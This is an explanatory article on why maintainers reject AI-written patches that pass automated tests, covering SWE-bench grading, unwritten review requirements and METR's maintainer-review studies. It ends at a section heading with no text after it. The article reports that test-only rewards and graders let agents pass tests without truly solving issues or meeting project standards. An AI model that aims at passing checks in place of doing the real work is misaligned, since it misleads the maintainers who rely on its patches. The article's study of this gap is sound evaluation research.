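# What code reviewers reject that test suites accept in AI-written patches

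## How tests and code review judge a patch

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task with little human help. It usually produces a patch (or diff), a set of line-by-line changes to a project's files. Software projects judge patches in two ways. Automated tests run the changed program and compare its output with what a developer expects. Maintainers, the people with authority to accept or refuse changes, read the patch itself. AI companies and researchers score coding agents mainly by tests, which are easy to run and repeat. But when maintainers reviewed patches that had passed every test used to grade them, they would have refused roughly half. Agents now write much of the world's new code, so it matters which method judges patches better.

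### From bug report to merge

A small change to Django, a Python web framework, shows the usual stages. It began with an issue, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests. In *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, Augustin (2019) reported that the function that checks a visitor's username and password did unnecessary work. Django can try several login systems in turn, so this function may be called without a username when a visitor's credentials belong to a different system. The function still queried the database, as Augustin noted, and then ran the password hasher, which is slow by design.

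Django hashes a password even when the username does not exist, so that an attacker cannot find real accounts by timing the responses. In the same report, Augustin addressed the possible objection that skipping the hasher would remove this protection, arguing that separate login systems take different times anyway because they run different code.

Augustin's patch for the issue adds two lines that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing. Maintainers receive a patch as a pull request (PR), which contains the changes and a description of them. On most large projects, opening a PR starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds the code and runs tests and style checks. If any of these fail, the author normally has to fix the patch before a reviewer looks at it.

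*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) describes how people then review the patch in rounds. The author submits code, and reviewers use the project's acceptance criteria, checklists and guidelines to either accept it or return it with comments. The author then revises and resubmits it, and this can repeat until the reviewers are satisfied. On GitHub, where Django and many other projects handle their pull requests, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. Administrators may require approvals before anyone can merge a patch into the main code, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests. An approval from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, does not count towards the required approvals either, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*.

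Django merged the login change. Its record of the issue ends with a short message giving the reason for the patch: there is no need to fetch a user from the database unless the visitor supplies both a username and a password.

Not all projects are this strict with everyone. Beller and colleagues looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review every change and found only two that did. Many well-known projects mostly reviewed code from newcomers. An agent's patch is in much the same position as a newcomer's, because it comes from outside the project and the agent has no record of earlier work there.

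### What a test can detect

An automated test is a short program that runs part of a larger program and checks the result. The manual for *unittest*, a standard Python testing tool, defines a test case as a check for a specific response to a particular set of inputs. In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, a function called kernS crashed when a user gave it the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test that accompanied the fix calls kernS with that expression and compares the answer with the correct one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as a model of a good test because it matches the bug report exactly and any valid repair will pass it.

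It is still a test of one expression. A project's test suite may hold thousands of such checks, but they cover only a sample of what the program might have to handle. In *Structured programming* (1969), Dijkstra argued that a program has too many possible inputs for anyone to demonstrate its correctness by sampling them, so testing can reveal bugs but cannot establish that none are left.

The Django patch shows how a test suite can miss a bug when no test uses the input that triggers it. Some websites have visitors log in with an email address instead of a username, so if the login function receives no username, it falls back to the field the site uses instead. The merged patch puts the new check below this fallback. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.2, prompted to recall the patch from memory, produced the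 same check but placed it above the fallback. In that position, the check would reject any visitor whose email address arrived in the email field, before the function had looked there. A test that logs in with an ordinary username passes on both versions, so detecting the difference requires a test that logs in through the substitute field.

Better sampling would catch that mistake, but not problems in the text of the code, which a test of this kind never examines. The login function would pass every test as long as it returned the right answers, even if it had a misleading name, repeated logic that exists elsewhere in Django, or came with two hundred lines of unrelated rewriting. The style checks in CI do analyze the text, but only for rules that someone has already programmed, such as a limit on line length.

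### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The standard way of scoring coding agents comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from past pull requests. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Trial runs then removed candidates that would not install or whose test results did not change with the fix, which left 2,294 tasks, including Augustin's login change.

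For each task, a script splits the original pull request by file name. Changes to test files become the test patch. Everything else, including documentation, becomes the golden patch, the human-written patch that the project merged. The benchmark's builders then ran the tests without and with the golden patch, and two groups of tests matter for the grade. Fail-to-pass tests fail without the golden patch and pass with it, so they check the repair. Pass-to-pass tests pass in both runs, so they check that the repair has not broken what already worked.

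An agent receives the repository as it stood before the fix, along with the text of the issue. It does not see the tests. Once it has produced a patch, the grading program proceeds as follows:

1. It restores the original code and installs it.
2. It adds the test patch, and then the agent's patch.
3. It runs the test files and reads the status of each test from the log.
4. It marks the task as resolved if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test has passed.

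A test missing from the log counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit. The agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

This procedure is narrower than a real project's checks. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in the other 60% a single test checks the whole repair. A median of 51 further tests check that earlier behaviour still works, but these come only from the test files that the original author changed. As a result, some patches that pass the benchmark break other tests in the project's full suite, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found and Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* The grading program also does not compare the agent's patch with the golden patch, so the score is the same if the original author updated the documentation and the agent did not.

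In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests, and released 500 of those that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Companies began to routinely report scores on it when announcing new models. The best model in the original 2023 experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full benchmark, and by February 2026 the top score on the Verified set was 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores that month, citing flawed tests and models that had seen the solutions in training. Grading by hidden tests is still the common method.

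Developers also use test results to train models. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, they have a model attempt the same task many times, run the tests on each attempt, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. If the tests are the only source of reward, a sprawling patch that passes gets the same reward as a tidy one.

### False accepts and false rejects

A test suite can fail a patch that a maintainer would judge good, which is a false reject, or pass one that a maintainer would judge bad, which is a false accept.

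False rejects happen when a test checks for something that a good solution doesn't need. One SWE-bench task involves a function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, that ignored one of its settings. The person who filed the issue reported this and asked whether something was missing. During review, the project decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test passes only if the program prints a warning with the exact wording the project chose, including the version numbers in which support will end. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for an agent that sees only the issue. An agent that guessed the project wanted a warning could still fail by wording it differently.

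False accepts are of two kinds. In the first, the patch has a functional defect, meaning that the program does the wrong thing on inputs the tests did not cover. The misplaced login check would be an example if no test used the substitute field. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that the tests in SWE-bench are often too weak to catch such defects, so patches pass without resolving the issue.

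A patch may also produce a working program but breach an unwritten requirement, which is a condition that reviewers enforce but that neither the task description nor the tests state. The requirement may be written in a contributor guide that the issue doesn't mention, or it may be visible only in how the surrounding code is built. Jimenez and colleagues noticed such breaches when they read a handful of early model patches. The models tended to solve only the stated problem, with little regard for the codebase's style, and tended not to use code that the project already had. They caution that running tests is not enough to judge generated code, which is often less readable or less thorough than a human's.

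The line between functional defects and unwritten requirements is not always clear. Backward compatibility means that code relying on the old version still works with the new one. This concerns behaviour, so a test written with enough foresight could check it. But the code that breaks often belongs to users outside the project, which the project's tests do not cover, and how much of the old behaviour to preserve is a policy decision. Backward compatibility therefore fits better among the unwritten requirements, while damage to the project's own features is a functional defect.

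Research on code review made a similar distinction well before coding agents existed. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters were "evolvability" defects, which make code harder to understand and modify but don't affect the software's visible functioning, so no method that runs the program can detect them. Beller and colleagues classified more than 1,400 changes made during review in two open-source projects and found the same 75 to 25 ratio.

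These proportions describe what reviewers find, not why they reject patches. Mäntylä and Lassenius counted as a defect anything the review team agreed fell short on quality, including naming and layout, and a reviewer may point out a poor variable name but still approve the patch. The less visible defects do slow development, though. In one experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, programmers worked on two systems that did the same things, but one was better structured. Adding features to the worse one took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer.

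The division matters for any count of bad patches because the two kinds call for different remedies. More and better tests will expose functional defects, but they will do little about working patches that the project does not want in their present form. A study that reports only how many test-passing patches reviewers rejected mixes the two. *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark that checks each patch for correct behaviour and for one chosen aspect of maintainability, separates them. Of 483 results, 36.2% passed both checks and 13.3% passed the functional tests but failed on maintainability. Just over a quarter of the patches that an ordinary benchmark would have counted as successes therefore had maintainability problems that its tests could not have found. The benchmark's tasks deliberately set up such failures, so the proportion in everyday work may be quite different.

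## The unwritten requirements reviewers enforce

An invented example shows what such a breach looks like. A small Python library has a function, `parse_date`, that turns text such as "2024-03-05" into a date. A user reports that it fails when the text ends in a space, as text copied from a spreadsheet sometimes does. The function is short:

```python
def parse_date(text, fmt="%Y-%m-%d"):
    return datetime.strptime(text, fmt).date()
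```

The `fmt` argument sets the date layout, which defaults to year, month, day. Python's `strptime` function reads dates and raises an error if any characters remain at the end. The same file already imports a helper, `trim`, which removes spaces from both ends of a string. A neighbouring function, `parse_amount`, uses `trim`.

Patch A changes one line:

```python
    return datetime.strptime(trim(text), fmt).date()
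```

Patch B replaces the whole function:

```python
def _remove_spaces(value):
    return value.strip()

def parse_date(text, date_format="%Y-%m-%d"):
    try:
        cleaned = _remove_spaces(text)
        parsed = datetime.strptime(cleaned, date_format)
    except ValueError:
        return None
    return parsed.date()
```

The library has three tests for this function. One parses a date with a trailing space, one parses a date without it, and one parses a day-first date with the layout given as the second argument. Both patches pass all three. A maintainer would probably merge Patch A after asking for a small addition or two, and would send Patch B back.

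### Written down, but not in the task

The bug report mentions none of the rules that Patch B breaks, but many large projects publish such rules. scikit-learn's *Contributing* guide has a checklist for pull requests that covers scope, tests, comments and documentation. The guide is a file in the project's `doc` folder, so an agent working on a copy of scikit-learn can read the rules even if the task never mentions them.

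Mäntylä and Lassenius, in one study, and Beller and colleagues, in another, classified about three quarters of review problems as maintainability problems. Engineers at Google, which reviews nearly every change to its code, have come to a similar view from experience. They care more about whether other people can understand a change and whether it will make sense as the codebase grows, and they write that checking correctness is not the main benefit they get from review. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, in *Critique*, a chapter on Google's review software, likewise give readability and maintainability as the main goal of review. These are the opinions of engineers at one very large company, but they fit the counts. The three-quarters figure does not describe the whole list below, though, because backward compatibility and error handling affect behaviour.

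### Scope discipline and small diffs

Scope discipline means changing only what the task needs. scikit-learn has contributors confirm that they modified no unrelated lines and kept to the scope stated in the issue. One line of `parse_date` caused the bug, but Patch B replaces the whole function, so a reviewer has to work out what the new version does and compare it with the old one.

A reviewer at Google may reject a patch, which engineers there call a CL (short for changelist), for its size alone. According to Google's *Small CLs*, 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too many, while 200 lines can be too many if they touch 50 files. Patch B is tiny by this measure, but it mixes a bug fix with refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Google's engineers normally put the two in separate patches, though they allow small cleanups, such as renaming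 a local variable, in the same patch as a fix.

The Linux kernel's *Submitting patches* has a similar rule of one logical change per patch, partly because of how kernel developers trace faults. If the kernel worked 100 patches ago and fails today, a developer can use git bisect to test the version halfway between, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the fault, and so on. This finds the responsible patch in about seven tests. The method depends on a kernel that builds and runs after every patch, as *Posting patches*, another kernel document, explains. It also helps if each patch does only one thing. A developer whose search ended at Patch B would still have to find out whether the new helper, the new name or the new error handling caused the fault. Changes can also be split too finely; one developer sent the kernel's mailing list 500 separate patches to a single file.

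Over-engineering, which means making code more general than necessary or adding features that may never be needed, is also a breach of scope. For example, a patch might add an option to `parse_date` to turn the trimming off. Google asks reviewers to watch especially for over-engineering, according to the copy of its reviewer guide in Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*.

Tests give the same result however many lines the author changed, and they pass with unused features in place.

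### Naming, formatting and idiom

Projects differ in naming, code layout and idiom, which is how programmers write common operations. Google describes such conventions as "sometimes arbitrary" in the introduction to its style guides, but adds that a large codebase is much easier to understand when all of it follows the same ones. For example, scikit-learn requires contributors to document a true-or-false setting as `bool` rather than `boolean`, though either word would work if everyone used it.

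In the date library, every function that takes a layout calls it `fmt`. Patch B's `date_format` is arguably the clearer name, but a programmer who has just used `parse_time` will type `fmt` and get an error. Consistency also helps with later changes. Google's engineers point out that a tool that updates every instance is easier to write when code always does a thing one way.

Tests don't check whether a patch follows a project's conventions, and the formatters and linters that check style in CI catch only some violations. The checklist in Django's *Submitting contributions* names five such tools, but many conventions take judgement to apply. Google's *Style Guides and Rules* gives the example of a rule that names should be "as descriptive as possible, within reason", and no linter can determine what is within reason.

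### Reuse of existing helpers

Patch B adds `_remove_spaces`, although the file already imports `trim`. The two functions do the same job, so no test can distinguish them. Suppose users later find that `trim` fails to remove an invisible character that some spreadsheets leave at the end of a cell. A maintainer corrects `trim`, which fixes every function that calls it, but `parse_date` still uses `_remove_spaces` and will have the bug until someone discovers the second copy.

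METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes in its *Research Update* a task it gave to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The task came from stdlib, a large JavaScript library, and was to write a function that cuts a string by grapheme clusters, the units that readers see as single characters, such as an emoji made of several codes. The human author counted the clusters with a function already in the library. The agent wrote a new helper that lists every boundary, and took the count from the list. The agent's version has the advantage of going through the string once, while the human's goes through it up to twice, but it would give stdlib's maintainers a second way of counting clusters to look after.

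In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) regard this as a typical failing of agents. They write that maintainers reject working code because it feels alien, as if its author had never read the project, and that rewritten helpers also make patches longer. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 seven tasks from a private codebase. Without project-specific guidance, its patches averaged 1.9 to 2.6 times the length of the human versions, depending on the run. Seven tasks from one codebase is a small sample, and length alone doesn't prove duplication, since extra error checks also make a patch longer.

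### Backward compatibility

Python lets a caller pass an argument either by position or by name. An accounting program outside the library uses the name:

```python
try:
    due = parse_date(row["due"], fmt="%d/%m/%Y")
except ValueError:
    bad_rows.append(row)
```

This caller breaks once its developers upgrade to a version with Patch B, because `parse_date` no longer accepts an argument called `fmt` and Python raises a `TypeError`. The program handles only `ValueError`, the error for an unreadable date, so it crashes at the first invoice. The library's tests don't reveal this because the only one that chooses a layout passes it by position. The accounting program may have tests that would, but the library's maintainers don't have them.

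Large projects do allow such renamings, but slowly. In scikit-learn, an author who renames a public parameter must keep the old name working for two releases. Anyone who uses the old name gets a warning that states which version changed it and which version will remove it. The author must also add a note to the documentation and a test that the warning appears only when it should. Django has a similar procedure, which includes a section in the release notes and an entry in a public timeline of planned removals. That is a lot of work for a slightly better name, and most reviewers would tell Patch B's author to keep `fmt`.

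A parameter name is at least part of what the library openly offers, but users also come to rely on behavior that nobody promised them. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who noticed that even very simple library changes caused failures in distant systems. Google's engineers write in their book on software engineering that once an API (the set of functions a piece of software offers to other programs) has enough users, its official promises no longer matter, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody."

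A hash table, a common way of storing a collection of items, returns them in no obvious order. Most programmers know not to rely on that order, but some write code that does, often without noticing, and their code breaks when a new version of the hash table stores the items differently. To prevent this, some languages shuffle the order on purpose. Other programmers then use the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers, and their programs would break if it were removed.

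Read literally, Hyrum's law would rule out bug fixes too. Even Patch A changes behaviour that someone may rely on, since they may want `parse_date` to reject input with a trailing space. Google's engineers conclude only that anyone judging the value of a change must account for the work of finding and repairing whatever it breaks. Patch A gives users something they asked for and will probably upset very few of them. Renaming the argument gains little and forces everyone who wrote `fmt=` to change their code. A test suite cannot weigh these effects, and a reviewer can do so only with some idea of who uses the function.

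### Error handling and module boundaries

Restoring the name `fmt` in Patch B would let the accounting program run again, but the program would no longer flag invoices with unreadable dates. The old function raised a `ValueError` when it could not read a date, and the program put that invoice on a list of bad rows for someone to check. Patch B catches the error inside `parse_date` and returns `None`, so the program would record the invoice with no due date, and nobody would find out until a payment was late.

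Many projects have a rule about where code should handle errors. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a convention that certain functions pass errors up to their callers instead of handling them. The function that meets an error often lacks the information to handle it. When an accounting program calls a function to read a date, for example, only the accounting program contains the rule that unreadable dates go on a list for a person to check.

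A test with an invalid date would have caught this breach, but the library has none. Even a good set of such tests would check the rule one function at a time, while a reviewer who knows the rule can also apply it to functions written after the tests.

The rule also differs between projects and between layers of the same project. In the stdlib task, the agent's function began with three checks that raise an error if an argument has the wrong type, while the human's had none. Neither choice is wrong, but a project has to decide whether its low-level functions check their inputs or rely on callers to pass valid ones, and a newcomer needs to know which it chose.

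Module boundaries are rules about which part of a program does which job. The date library keeps its text-cleaning code in a separate file, but Patch B puts some in the date file. At Google, a patch needs approval from an owner of the directory it changes as well as from an ordinary reviewer. The owner considers whether the code belongs there, how hard it will be to maintain, and whether the team has the expertise. Tests call a function and check what it returns, which doesn't depend on which file the code is in.

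### Tests that would catch the bug

A bug fix should come with a regression test, which reproduces the bug so that nobody can bring it back unnoticed. Django and scikit-learn also require the test to fail on the old code and pass on the new. If Patch A adds a test that parses "2024-03-05" without the trailing space, the test will pass, but it would also have passed before the fix, and it will still pass if someone later removes `trim`.

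Tests do not test themselves, as the guide that Advinans copied puts it, so a human has to consider whether each one would fail if the code broke. scikit-learn also has an automatic coverage check, which fails if the tests never run a new line of code. The test without the space would pass this check because it runs the corrected line. A better check, which is easy to automate, is to run the new tests on the old code and see whether they fail.

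SWE-bench doesn't penalize an agent for writing no tests of its own, but in a real project, the tests for a fix don't exist until the person fixing the bug writes them.

### The same bug elsewhere

The date library has a sibling function with the same flaw:

```python
def parse_time(text, fmt="%H:%M"):
    return datetime.strptime(text, fmt).time()
```

Neither patch addresses the same problem with times. The user complained only about dates, so a test for the complaint will cover only dates. If nobody looks further, another user will report the problem with times, and a maintainer will have to go through the process again.

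Finding other instances of a bug means reading code that the patch does not change. Google tells its reviewers to read such code anyway, because review software usually shows only a few lines around each edit and a problem may be visible only in the whole file. Neither scikit-learn's pull request checklist nor Django's has an item about looking for the same bug elsewhere, so reviewers who ask for this are relying on experience.

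The request may also conflict with scope discipline, depending on the project. Under the kernel's rule it does not, because the same change made in many files counts as one logical change and belongs in one patch. scikit-learn ties the scope to what the issue states, here only `parse_date`, so a reviewer there could reasonably want a second issue and pull request. An unsure author can mention `parse_time` in the description and let the maintainer choose.

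### Documentation and changelog entries

The date library's manual has an example that calls `parse_date` with `fmt`. After Patch B, anyone who copies it gets an error. Google's reviewers check that a patch updates the documentation whenever it changes how people build, test, use or release the code, and that it deletes instructions for removed features. Some projects run the examples in their manuals as tests, which would catch this error but not outdated prose or an undocumented new feature.

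A changelog lists what changed in each release, and users read it to find out whether an upgrade will affect them. The rules for entries differ between projects, so a contributor who moves from one to another and keeps the same habits can get them wrong. In scikit-learn, any change likely to affect users needs an entry, which would include the trailing-space fix. In Django, a fix needs a release note if maintainers will also add it to the current stable version, but not if it goes only into the main branch, which holds the code for the next version.

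Even the form of a changelog entry can be hard to guess. According to scikit-learn's *Changelog instructions*, each entry is a small separate file named with the pull request number and the type of change. The number does not exist until the author opens the pull request, so an agent that hands over its patch before then cannot name the file correctly. A missing entry would not make any of the program's tests fail.

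### A description that gives the reason

Reviewers expect to learn from the description what a patch does and why. Google's *Writing good CL descriptions* calls "Fix bug" inadequate because it identifies neither the bug nor the repair. scikit-learn rejects titles that contain only "Fix" and an issue number for much the same reason. Linux kernel developers want a description of the problem whether the patch is a one-line fix or 5,000 lines of new code. For Patch A, two sentences would do: "Ignore spaces around dates in parse_date. Text copied from spreadsheets often ends in a space, which caused a ValueError."

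People other than the reviewer will read a patch's description, because it stays in the project's history. The developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, suggest imagining an engineer who needs to understand the change five years from now. That engineer can see from the code that `parse_date` calls `trim`, but not that users needed it to. Without the reason, someone may remove the call as unnecessary. Tests don't check the description, since it is not part of the program.

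The scikit-learn project also requires the author to understand the reason. Its checklist describes understanding the submitted code as most important, and its policy on AI tools requires contributors to be able to explain every change when a reviewer asks. The project also doesn't want AI-generated text in descriptions because it says such text makes contributions harder to assess, so even an excellent description could break a rule if an agent wrote it.

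### General rules, local rules and taste

Most of these requirements have a general core that nearly any maintainer would recognise, with details that vary by project. The rest reflect an individual reviewer's taste.

| Requirement | General | Local to a project | One reviewer's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One purpose per patch | Size limits; which cleanups may go in with a fix | Where to split a borderline patch |
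| Naming, formatting, idiom | Match the surrounding code | The conventions themselves | Which of two acceptable names is nicer |
| Reuse | Call an existing helper | Which helpers exist and where | Whether two similar lines deserve a shared helper |
| Backward compatibility | Do not break users without warning | Length of notice; which functions count as public | Whether a clearer name is worth the trouble |
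| Error handling and boundaries | Do not hide errors | Where to handle them; which file does which job | How to word an error message |
| Tests | Fail before the fix, pass after it | Coverage rules; where tests go | How many extra cases to add |
| Same bug elsewhere | Look for it | Same patch or a separate one | How far to look |
| Documentation | Keep instructions true | When a changelog entry is due, and its form | Phrasing |
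| Description | Say what changed and why | Title format; rules on AI-written text | Length and tone |

An agent might learn the requirements in the general column by reading a lot of code and code reviews, but it can learn those in the local column only from the project itself.

Google tries to keep personal taste from deciding code reviews. Its style guide settles whatever it covers, and reviewers who ask for something it doesn't cover should mark the comment "Nit:", short for nitpick, so that the author knows it is optional. Reviewers may propose a different approach if it would be easier to understand or work better, but not just because they would have written the code differently. Not every project has such a rule, and an author outside Google may not be able to tell whether a request comes from the project or only from the reviewer.

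How strictly these requirements apply also depends on how long people will keep the code. Google's engineers estimate that the useful life of a program can vary by a factor of about 100,000, from minutes to decades. Patch B is fine for a script that someone will run only once. METR similarly cautions that its test cases came from two large, mature projects with hundreds of contributors and very high standards. Many software projects require much less.

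## Experiments in which maintainers reviewed test-passing patches

METR has twice had people review test-passing patches to find out whether they were mergeable, meaning good enough for a maintainer to accept unchanged. Its own staff did the reviewing on a small scale in August 2025, and working maintainers did it in March 2026.

### The first study: 18 issues

The first study followed from a trial METR ran in early 2025, which found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20% (Becker, Rush et al., 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Yet on benchmarks graded by tests, agents were completing tasks of similar length on their own. METR suspected that test-based grading overstated what agents could do, so it had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from the trial without human help.

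Fifteen of the issues came from stdlib, the JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Each issue had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the agent a working copy of the project and internet access, but not the human author's tests. It discarded runs in which the agent found the human's finished patch on GitHub.

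The agent passed all of the human author's tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points at 95% confidence. METR's staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 issues. Four of these 15 patches had passed the tests. The reviewers judged none of the 15 mergeable, and recorded five kinds of failure:

| Failure | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
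| Major parts of the work lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Linting, formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core functionality, the two columns are similar, so passing the tests did not help predict whether a patch had documentation or clean formatting. The sample is very small, however, and a single patch changes the right-hand column by 25 points. Every patch had at least three of the five problems.

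Some of these requirements were in the agent's instructions. METR told the agent to run any linters the project had, but three of the four passing patches still had linting, formatting or type errors. METR also told the agent to include in the pull request any scripts it had used for testing, which many maintainers would not want.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the agent's patches mergeable. For patches that passed the tests, the estimated average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task. Both estimates are rough guesses by people who could see the human version, which they had not written.

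Two of METR's examples suggest that test results are a poor guide to how much work remains. In Hypothesis, users can register their own way of generating values for a type. The agent's patch for one issue ignored these registrations and failed two tests, and METR estimated that it would take 20 minutes to fix. For stdlib, the agent wrote a function that applies an operation to every element of an array. The function passed the tests but lacked adequate tests of its own, proper documentation and correct formatting, and METR estimated that these problems would take 30 minutes to fix.

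The study's main weakness is its reviewers, METR staff who didn't maintain either project and knew that an agent had written the patches. The sample of four passing patches is also very small. If half of all such patches were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain none about one time in 16.

### The second study: blind review by maintainers

In the second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed patches to their own projects. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a test runner). METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

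The patches were for issues in SWE-bench Verified, which has 95 from these three projects. Epoch AI, a research institute, had already run five models on them: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the agents' patches and 47 of the human-written golden patches. The tasks were much smaller than in the first study, with golden patches changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500.

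METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state before the fix. It told the maintainers that humans had written some of the patches, but not who had written each one. Maintainers may sometimes have guessed, since agents have recognisable habits and a maintainer might remember a patch that the project merged. Each maintainer reviewed several patches for the same issue in separate batches, and METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient over time.

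METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. Continuous integration would not run on such old versions of the code, so the maintainers had no test results or style checks, only an assurance that the patch had passed an automated grader. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. This favours the agents, because all four passing patches in the first study lacked adequate tests, and a scikit-learn maintainer would normally send such a patch back.

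The lack of CI could have helped or hurt the agents. Their patches weren't automatically rejected for breaking a style rule, but in a live project the agents could have read the CI error and fixed it before a human reviewed the patch. The age of the issues probably helped the agents, since the models may have seen the real fixes in training.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches and a much smaller share of the agents' patches. On average, a model's test pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of issues on which maintainers would have merged its patch. After METR adjusted for how strictly the maintainers judged human work, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

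### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The adjusted score is the maintainers' acceptance rate for a model's patches divided by their acceptance rate for golden patches, the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of issues and accept 68% of golden patches, the model's adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. A score of 100% would mean that maintainers accepted the model's patches as often as golden patches. Test scores are not adjusted, because every golden patch passes the tests.

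This is why the adjusted gap is smaller. Let *T* be the average percentage of issues on which a model passed the tests, and *M* the average percentage on which maintainers would have merged its patch. METR's two results are then:

- *T* − *M* = 34.9
- *T* − *M* / 0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives *T* ≈ 58 and *M* ≈ 23, and the adjusted merge rate, *M* / 0.68, is about 33. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the patches that passed the tests, or about 42% after the adjustment. In METR's summary, maintainers would reject roughly half even after the adjustment, slightly more than the 42% calculated from these averages.

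Some correction is necessary because reviewers often disagree about the same patch. Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021), in *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, studied almost 50,000 reviews in two large open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt, and found opposing scores on 15% to 37% of the patch revisions. In one case, a Qt reviewer gave a patch the highest score and another gave it the lowest because it did not cover enough. They argued for five days, and the patch's author eventually gave up. Opinions differ even on whether a patch is correct, which should be easier to settle. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches and were unanimous on only 62.4%.

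Dividing the acceptance rate by 68% corrects for good patches that reviewers reject, but not for bad patches that they accept. Suppose that 50 of 100 test-passing patches are good, and that maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They would accept 34 good patches and 5 bad ones, 39 in all, which is about the rate METR found. Dividing 39 by 0.68 gives about 57, seven more than the actual number of good patches.

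Maintainers do accept bad patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged agent patches meant to make programs faster, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) found that the odds of needing a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for merged agent pull requests as for merged human ones in the same projects. Neither result shows how often METR's maintainers, who were paid to review small bug fixes, would accept bad patches, but the rate is unlikely to be zero, so in this respect the adjustment probably makes the agents look better than they are.

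Dividing by 68% may also be unfair to the agents. If maintainers accepted some golden patches because they recognised them, they would accept fewer than 68% of good patches they had never seen, and METR should have divided by a smaller number. Some of the other 32% may have been rejected through inconsistency, but maintainers may have had good reason to refuse others, because a project's standards can rise over the years. In that case, the adjusted score still compares agents with past human work, but it no longer estimates how many of the agents' patches are good.

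The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't account for this. By the usual margin-of-error formula, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. For the gap to disappear, the baseline would have to be about 39%, meaning that maintainers would reject six in ten of the human patches that their projects had merged. There is little doubt that a gap exists for these patches and these reviewers, though its size is uncertain.

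METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable, and their answers support this finding. About 85% of the human-written golden patches scored 80% or higher, so reviewers judged human work nearly finished much more often than they judged it ready to merge. If a score of 80% counts as success, the unadjusted gap is 23.8 points, and adjusting for the 85% baseline reduces it to about 18.

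In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, attributed many of the code-quality rejections to the maintainers' personal opinions. Personal opinion may well explain individual decisions, but the maintainers applied the same tastes to human patches, without knowing who had written them, and accepted far more of them.

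The result may depend on which maintainers METR recruited. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether pytest's larger gap reflects the project's standards or the individual reviewer's. METR's standard error of 2.7 points reflects chance variation among patches, so it understates how much the result might change with four different maintainers.

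METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failing patches from 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one of those issues. METR did not choose these patches at random, however, and other evidence suggests that the tests reject valid patches more often than this check found. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) loosened tests in SWE-bench Verified that seemed to require details missing from the issue. At least 64% of the regraded patches for those tasks then passed, compared with 32% for tasks that had not looked suspicious.

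A patch that passes a looser test is not necessarily mergeable, so loosening the tests would probably have only a modest effect on METR's result. If maintainers would have merged one in ten of the failing patches, the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 18.

### Why maintainers rejected the patches

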